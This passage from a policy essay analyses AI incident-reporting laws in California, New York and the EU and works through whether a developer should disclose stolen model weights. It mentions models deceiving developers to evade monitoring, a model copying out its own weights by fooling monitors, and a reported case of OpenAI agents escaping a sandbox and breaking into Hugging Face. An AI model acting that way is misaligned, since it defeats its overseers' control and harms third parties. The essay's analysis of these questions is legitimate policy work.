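- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
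- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

If a developer finds that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, it therefore doesn't have to report the theft to California unless the theft has already hurt someone. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it covers only incidents that meet the definition. Even after an injury, the developer would have to trace the injury to a stolen copy of the model, which it cannot monitor. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital and patients died, the hospital would probably not know which model had written the attackers' code.

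California considered a much broader rule. In July 2025 the bill covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them, whether or not anyone was injured (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September the Legislature had added the injury condition and dropped property damage from the clause on loss of control.

The July wording was probably too broad, since it would have covered an engineer who opened the wrong folder. The Legislature could have fixed this by limiting the clause to weights that leave the company. The injury condition excludes trivial cases, but it also excludes serious ones until someone is injured, which is too late for a report to prevent that injury.

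The other categories wouldn't require a developer to report that a spy had copied its model's weights. A leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by what a model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, and a person copying files fits neither. A later analysis by the same committee explains that the bill excluded lost equity value from property damage, so a collapse in the developer's share price wouldn't count either. The fourth category might cover a model that copied out its own weights by fooling its monitors.

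SB 53 puts some indirect pressure on a developer that hides a theft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, so a company that promised in its framework to report thefts would have to report them. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that knew of a theft could therefore break the law by assuring the public that its weights were safe, though it could avoid this by saying nothing.

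### The first test of the law

SB 53 had its first real test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

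Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, had found the question harder. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they ruled out the three categories that require harm but found it unclear whether the fourth applied. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without deceiving anyone. It was also hard to show that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage had materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, because the law exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills.

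A developer has to work through these questions within 15 days, probably before it has finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because officials need the report to find out whether an incident was dangerous. Their objection applies even more strongly to weight theft. A company that has just found an intruder may not know whether the intruder took any files, and it can't know whether somebody will later use them to hurt people.

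California treats stolen personal data much more strictly than stolen models. KQED reports that companies in the state must disclose data breaches. An AI developer that lost its customers' usernames and passwords would generally have to tell those customers, but if the intruder took its best model, these two laws would not require it to tell anyone.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

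New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both laws as stronger than California's, but Arnold and Llerena note that all three define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's shorter deadline does not affect thefts that fall outside that definition.

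By contrast, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a person or the model itself does the copying, and even if nobody is injured. The code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

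The code also requires updates while an incident remains unresolved and a final report afterwards, whereas California makes amendments optional. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. OpenAI has signed the code, so it could have to report a theft in San Francisco to the EU within five days without having to report it to California. American officials might then hear about the theft from Europe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

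The European approach has its own weaknesses. A developer still has to decide whether a breach is serious, and OpenAI found that its agents' takeover of a German wiki didn't fit neatly into the code's categories. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the reporting works, because the public would not necessarily know if a company had already told the AI Office about a stolen model.

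### Proposals for wider reporting

Before any of these laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should report safety-critical information selectively to government, industry and civil society. Developers hold much of this information, and outsiders need it to reduce the risks. The state laws on critical safety incidents require reports only to government, so other companies and civil society must rely on what officials share.

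Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more kinds of incidents, including model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been harmed. Developers would also report other events that would change what officials or the public believe about the risks, such as an unexpected result in biology or hacking, or a failure of the company's security. Because the first report is so short, Arnold and Llerena think it can cover many more incidents, and lawmakers could keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

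Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies request more information by writing detailed rules and investigating serious cases, because nobody can list every useful question beforehand. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, people wanted to know how OpenAI had detected it, how soon it had told the affected parties, whether there had been earlier warnings and whether any harm was continuing. None of these questions are on California's form.

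To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest a brief notice while the company is still responding to an incident, a full account later, and periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer isn't worse off for looking hard for problems. They also think companies need firm assurances that officials will protect their confidential information.

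Arnold and Llerena propose that states share the reports they receive with their governors and legislators, and with the federal government when national security is involved. Where appropriate, officials could also warn the public and vulnerable companies. They can usually do this without breaking the promise of confidentiality, by describing the software flaw without naming the victim.

Arnold and Llerena nonetheless see a drawback to keeping too much private. Outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked some of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack after reading public accounts of it. Most of the people who could make sense of a strange incident don't work for a government and would never see a confidential report.

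OpenAI also called on California, on 21 August 2026, to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing, The Next Web reports. It wanted the law to cover incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover someone breaking into OpenAI and stealing a model.

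In November, the recommendations of a panel that Newsom had convened included wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wanted to shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. One of the panel's four experts, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues.

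Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). For weight theft, removing the injury condition would matter far more than shortening the deadline. SB 53's required annual review probably won't lead to removing that condition, because it covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

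### Stolen reports, thin staffing and closed files

A government's collection of incident reports would be worth stealing, because a full account of a weight theft would describe the developer's weaknesses. SB 53 explicitly requires Cal OES to restrict access to reports about the internal use of models and to guard them, but it has no equally explicit requirement for all incident reports. A thief would learn little from the short reports that California requires today. The danger would grow if lawmakers demanded more detail or if several states each collected a copy.

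A state could reduce the danger by requiring only a brief notice and inspecting the detailed records at the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a few outside auditors see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's, so a developer might eventually need to file only one report in the United States.

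Agencies may also lack the staff to act on the reports they receive. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urges governments to build up their capacity quickly. Arnold and Llerena similarly expect state governments to struggle with matters of national security. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would be such a matter. Cal OES couldn't pursue the thief abroad, so its most useful response would be to get the report to the FBI within hours.

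California already has some capacity to build on. Cal OES runs a cybersecurity centre, whose web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, covers both SB 53 and a national body through which states share warnings about cyberattacks. The office has also hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. But the office competes with AI developers for such people. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

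The hardest objection to answer is that confidential reports can hide official inaction. If Cal OES received a report of a stolen model and did not act on it for a month, the public would have no way to find out. The developer could say that it had told the government, and officials could say that the developer was dealing with it. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) observed that the law's transparency measures stopped short of full public visibility. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

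The annual reports may not help much, because Cal OES has to summarise the incidents it reviewed but doesn't have to describe what it did about them. If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether companies had none, failed to report them or had only incidents that fell outside the definition. The Legislature could easily require Cal OES to publish more, such as how long it took to forward each report and whether it warned anyone, without exposing developers' secrets.

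Outside auditors could be a further check. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to examine non-public records for risks, including model theft, and to publish summaries. An auditor could confirm, without describing any thefts, that a developer had reported all those it knew of. But the audits feasible now can't rule out serious deception by the company, and auditors depend on developers for future work. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. CalMatters reports that Newsom's panel suggested considering whether state officials should assign the auditors instead.

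### Whether public notice reduces harm

There is better evidence about compulsory public notice, because California has required companies to tell people about stolen personal data since 2003 and other states adopted similar laws in different years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used these staggered dates to compare changes in identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law with those in states that had not yet. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

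A notification law would have prevented about 61 of every 1,000 identity thefts that breaches would otherwise have caused in a state. The true effect may have been larger, because breach notices can prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have missed or ignored, and these extra reports make the law look less effective. Still, the reduction is modest, given that people can take steps against identity theft once they are warned.

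Breach notices can reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive one can close an account or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending one. The first way doesn't apply to stolen weights, because people can't protect themselves from that theft by closing an account.

The second could apply to weight theft. A developer that expected to have to announce a theft might spend more on preventing one. A confidential report would probably put less pressure on it, because customers and investors wouldn't learn of the theft. But the size of the effect on identity theft doesn't indicate how large this effect would be. Researchers can compare the number of identity thefts from state to state, but weight thefts are too rare for a similar study to measure whether a law prevented any.

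Other developers may be the nearest equivalent to the account holders, because they can look for the same intruder in their own networks. People who run hospitals, banks and power grids could also prepare for attacks if they knew that criminals had obtained a powerful model. A confidential report protects these organisations only if the government passes on a warning. SB 53 lists the bodies that Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to, and all are parts of government.

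## A hypothetical theft of frontier model weights, worked through

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, so the hardest disclosure decision remains untested in the known cases. A hypothetical theft is therefore the best available way to compare a developer's options. Such a theft is plausible enough that in late 2026 a member of Congress and former security officials were asking whether developers were ready for one.

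### Khanna's letters and the developers' defences

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna wrote that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity with a stolen advanced model, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. If they later answered Khanna in private, outsiders might not know.

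Khanna was right to ask about attempts as well as thefts, because a company that knows of no theft may still have caught several intruders looking for its weights. But a list of every attempt could include thousands of phishing e-mails. The company would give a more useful answer by reporting how many intruders had taken over an account or machine with access to the weights.

His question became more pressing on 4 December, when the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level too low to stop a leading intelligence service. Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, who thinks the companies could work much harder on security and the law should make them do so. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights. In its August risk report, it had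 written that it did not believe any leading developer had yet reached the level needed against leading intelligence services.

Better protection will take time. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said both companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These steps could slow their work on new models, so each company has a reason to put them off as long as its competitors do the same. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments from the government.

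The possible damage has also grown. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. If a stolen model could reproduce the code-breaking discoveries the AI companies made in 2026, thieves might be able to read messages they had stored for years.

### Two scenarios in which a state steals the weights

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three hypothetical emergencies to examine how ready the US government was for threats from AI. In one, an American developer has a model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. The developer decides its safeguards are inadequate and plans to pause for at least a few months. US intelligence has picked up signs that foreign governments know about the model and may be planning an attack. A foreign power then steals the weights,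 probably with help from an insider, and uses the model to build stronger ones.

In this scenario, nearly all the information goes to the government. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular official interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, auditors inside the companies and an emergency unit that would alert national security advisers. They focus on preventing theft because weights "cannot be 'unreleased'" and because, after a theft, the government might have to negotiate with everyone who held a copy.

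Wasil and colleagues do not include a step for telling other developers or the public about the theft. This is understandable in a paper about the federal government, but it leaves out the companies the same thief might attack next. They do suggest that officials work more closely with the leading labs to improve security quickly, which would be hard without telling the labs at least part of the reason.

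*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The company's leaders tell the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese company that received the model. Before the theft, OpenBrain had kept the model secret from the public, and only a small group of its staff, a few dozen US officials and China's spies inside the company knew everything it could do.

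In AI Futures Project's related story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the White House responds to the theft of Agent-2 by putting military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three leading American companies. The two competitors would presumably learn that something had gone wrong, even if nobody gave them a full account.

These stories are useful because their writers thought carefully about a theft and still said little about disclosure beyond a report to the government. The stories are not evidence of how a real government would behave.

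### An invented case

Suppose a leading American developer discovers that an outsider took over an engineer's account and used it for nine nights. Network records show large transfers to a rented server abroad, but some of the records are missing. The company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the intruder took a full copy of its best model. The intruder's tools resemble those of a state-backed group, although a criminal could have bought or imitated them.

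The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company had let only a few vetted organisations use it. The intruder got in through an unknown flaw in a remote-access program that four other developers also use. The company has shut down the engineer's account, and the intruder has probably noticed.

The developer has five main options. In the table, each row adds to the people who could act in the row above.

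| Option | Who could act on the news | What the thief or a third party would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The developer | Nothing, unless an employee talks |
| Government only | Investigators, intelligence agencies and officials who protect important networks | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Government and peers | The four developers that use the same program | Little, if the warning describes the flaw and leaves out the theft |
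| Public notice without detail | Hospitals, banks, software makers, smaller developers, investors and voters | That a copy probably exists and the company knows |
| Full public account | Independent researchers who could check the evidence | Which model it was, how the thief got in, how the company found out and whom it suspects |

A developer that keeps the theft secret can still limit the harm. It still has the model, and probably more computing power than the thief, so it could search widely used software for the flaws the thief is likely to find and report them to the software makers without explaining why. But software makers receive a lot of reports, and one that doesn't know a thief has a model that can find the same flaw may leave the repair until next month. The developer is also unlikely to find out on its own where the copy went.

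Government agencies could help with both problems. They could press software makers to hurry, compare the intruder's tools with those from other cases, and ask cloud companies to look for signs that somebody is running the model on rented chips. That help is worth some loss of control and a small risk of a leak.

OpenAI told the government before the public in a real case that autumn. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that on 30 September, the date of Khanna's letters, a team searching for surveillance equipment found a hidden recording device in an OpenAI conference room. The company traced it to an engineer and gradually limited his access to its systems and offices. It coordinated his dismissal with the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI told the public on 13 October and said it had no indications that the engineer had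 improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Those thirteen days of silence had an obvious purpose, and the arrest gave OpenAI a natural time to speak. In the hypothetical case there may never be an arrest, so the developer and the government would have to set a date to reconsider their silence, preferably in their first conversation.

The four peers also need to hear quickly, because they can switch off the remote-access program and search their records for the same tools. In a worked example by O'Brien and colleagues, a company finds that people are misusing its model. It limits how often customers can use the model, explains the limit to them, and informs both government, through CISA, and peers, through the Frontier Model Forum. The limit is the company's main way of reducing misuse in that example. A developer can't limit the use of a stolen model this way, so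 it has to rely much more on warnings.

In a public notice without detail, the company might say that an intruder had probably copied one of its models, that it had told the government and other developers, and that anyone running important systems should install security updates promptly. The notice would reach thousands of organisations that no private warning could. Reporters would probably guess within hours which model was stolen, since the company has only a few worth stealing, but the method and the suspect would be easier to hide.

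A full account would let outside experts test the company's reasoning about who was responsible, and it would help any developer that nobody had thought to warn. Publishing it too early would also give other thieves a working route into four companies. Explaining how the company noticed the transfers could help the next intruder avoid detection even after everyone had fixed the flaw, so the company might reasonably never publish that part.

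The developer can combine these options. It could tell the government within a day, warn its peers as soon as it could describe the flaw, and publish most of the details months later. The difficult decision is whether and when to issue the short public notice. For a listed company, the SEC's four-day rule might settle both questions once the company judged the theft material.

### What the numbers would have to be

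A simple calculation can show what this decision depends on by comparing the harm that warned peers avoid with the harm from proliferation signalling, where the announcement leads somebody else to the stolen copy. All the numbers are invented, and 100 units represents the harm done if another developer loses a model of similar strength.

- Each of the four peers has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights through the same flaw if nobody warns it, and a 4 percent chance if somebody does.
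- There is an 80 percent chance that the thief has a full copy.
- If the copy exists, a public notice raises the chance that a second party gets hold of it from 5 percent to 15 percent.
- A second party with the copy would do 100 units of harm.

The harm avoided by warning the peers is

4 × (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 24 units

and the harm added by signalling is

0.80 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 8 units

If a public notice were the only way to warn the peers, it would prevent three times as much harm as it caused. But this result assumes that another theft and a second party with the copy would be equally harmful. If H is the harm from another theft and S is the harm done by a second party, the notice is worthwhile only when

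0.24 × H > 0.08 × S

which means that S must be less than three times H. That may well be false. A thief that already has one leading model gains much less from a second model of similar strength, so H might be only 30 units. The warning would then avoid about 7 units of harm, slightly less than the 8 that signalling adds. Alternatively, a state might use the model sparingly for spying, while a criminal gang that got hold of the copy would attack anyone who might pay. If S were 400 units, signalling would add 32 units of harm against the 24 avoided.

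The developer can avoid most of this problem by warning the peers privately. Suppose each of the four has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the warning, and that every leak reveals the theft. The chance of at least one leak is then about 19 percent, so the expected harm from signalling falls from 8 units to about 1.5. The assumption that reverses the answer for a public notice therefore doesn't reverse it for a private warning, which would remain worthwhile until S was about 16 times H.

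Peers can hear the news another way, so the benefit to them can't justify a public notice. To be justified, the notice would have to prevent more than 8 units of harm among everyone else. If the first thief would do 100 units of harm with the copy, and there is an 80 percent chance that the copy exists, the expected harm is 80 units, and the notice would have to prevent more than a tenth of it.

A tenth may be hard to achieve. Breach-notice laws reduced identity theft from breaches by only about 6 percent, even though recipients could do something specific, such as closing an account. The comparison is loose, but a vague request to install updates promptly would probably achieve less than an instruction to install particular ones. The developer could improve the odds by using its own copy of the model to find serious software flaws, waiting a few weeks for the vendors to fix them, and announcing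 the theft on the day the fixes came out, so that people would have specific updates to install.

### Whether the public is entitled to know

The calculation counts only harm that people could avoid by acting on the news. People may be entitled to hear it even if they can do nothing to protect themselves. When a foreign government or a gang obtains a dangerous capability from a company, everyone faces a new risk. Voters must also decide how to respond, for example whether to support stricter security rules or let companies train more powerful models under the same security. They can hardly judge Neuberger's demand for tougher requirements without knowing that the existing protections have failed.

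The developer and government officials would otherwise make these decisions alone, and they are badly placed to do so. The developer failed to protect the model, officials may have failed to insist on better security, and both would benefit if nobody asked what went wrong. Wasil and colleagues quote an open letter that William Saunders attached to his Senate testimony, in which the signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. If the theft were kept secret, the company might tell only a few employees, which would weaken even that check.

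This is a strong argument for disclosing the theft eventually, though not for disclosing it at once. Elections and new laws take months or years, so a notice two months after the theft would serve voters almost as well as one the next morning. Voters also don't need to know which program the intruder exploited.

One reply is that the news could cause panic, and people might stop trusting online banking, for example, or rush to withdraw money. Careful wording can reduce this risk. Daily Sabah reported that US officials in December called the code-breaking discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption but said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A notice about stolen weights could be just as direct about the danger and its limits.

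The danger of retaliation is more serious. In the hypothetical case, the evidence against a state consists mostly of tools that somebody else could have copied. After a public announcement, a president might face demands to strike back before the intelligence agencies were sure whom to blame. The United States might then attack a country that had not taken the model, and the real thief might have imitated that country's tools to provoke such an attack. Even a correct accusation could start an exchange of cyberattacks that harmed people with no part in the theft.

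Keeping the public uninformed does not remove this danger. In *AI 2027* the president orders cyberattacks after a report to the White House. Wasil and colleagues list "defend forward", in which the government disrupts a suspected attacker's operations before an attack, among the ways to prevent a theft. Officials would presumably plan that in secret too. Secrecy relieves a government of public pressure to retaliate, but it also leaves fewer people who can point out weak evidence.

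The risk of retaliation is a good reason to leave the suspected country out of the first notice and give diplomats a few weeks to talk privately, but a much weaker reason to conceal the theft for years. People will still guess who was responsible, and many would assume it was China, so the notice should say that investigators have not established who did it.

### Changing the facts

If the thief is a criminal who offers the weights for sale, secrecy protects much less, because potential buyers already know that a copy may exist. The seller still has to prove that the copy is genuine, so the developer should not help by confirming that it is. Police may also want time to pose as buyers. But the developer should notify the public sooner than it would after a theft by a state, perhaps within days, because many more attackers could soon have the model and would probably use it against ordinary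 businesses and hospitals.

The developer could issue a warning without confirming that the files offered for sale are genuine. It could say that someone had broken into its systems and that organisations should prepare for more capable attacks. Many readers would connect the break-in to the files, but a buyer would be less sure they were genuine than if the company named the model.

Signalling hardly matters when the stolen model is weak. If anyone can already download something just as good, a second party gains almost nothing from the stolen copy, and the developer has no security reason to hide the theft. It should still warn its peers, because the flaw that exposed a weak model at one company could expose the best model at another. The 24 units of avoided harm in the calculation stay the same. The developer should compare the stolen model with those that anyone can download, not just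 with its own newest one, because a two-year-old model may still be better than the free ones at a dangerous task.

If the developer only suspects that the intruder copied the weights, it might put the chance at 20 percent instead of 80. This lowers the expected harm from signalling to 2 units, because no announcement can lead anyone to a copy that does not exist. The peers gain just as much from hearing about the flaw, as long as the break-in itself is certain. Uncertainty about the theft is therefore a poor reason to delay a private warning, and the peers' own searches may help resolve it. If two of them find the same intruder near their weights, the suspicion becomes much more credible.

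Uncertainty is a better reason to delay a public notice. If developers announced every theft they thought 20 percent likely, and their estimates were accurate, about four out of five announcements would be false alarms, and people would soon ignore them. The developer could set a deadline, perhaps 30 days away, for deciding whether to disclose based on the evidence it had. Without a deadline, it could wait indefinitely for missing records that may never turn up.

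The hardest variation is one in which a government asks the developer to stay silent with no end date. Suppose officials have found the server that holds the copy and want to see who connects to it. The developer should probably agree at first, since an announcement could cause the thief to move the copy. But it should ask for the reason in writing, a review date, and clarification on whether the request covers the other developers. Issuing a warning about the remote-access program without mentioning the theft would rarely endanger the operation, and withholding that warning would leave four companies exposed.

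The company could also refuse a government request for silence. If it were listed and judged the theft material, it could not agree to stay silent indefinitely, because the SEC's rule limits how long the government can delay disclosure. A private company could agree to stay silent forever, and then nobody outside the company and the government would be able to object.

Members of Congress could provide a check. A developer that received a letter like Khanna's could offer a classified briefing to the committees that oversee the agencies involved, so that they would know about the theft even while the public did not. Officials might have a good reason to limit that briefing to a few members, but it's hard to think of one for excluding all of them for years. In the meantime, the developer should not assure customers or investors that its weights are safe, because agreeing to keep quiet would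 not justify lying to them.
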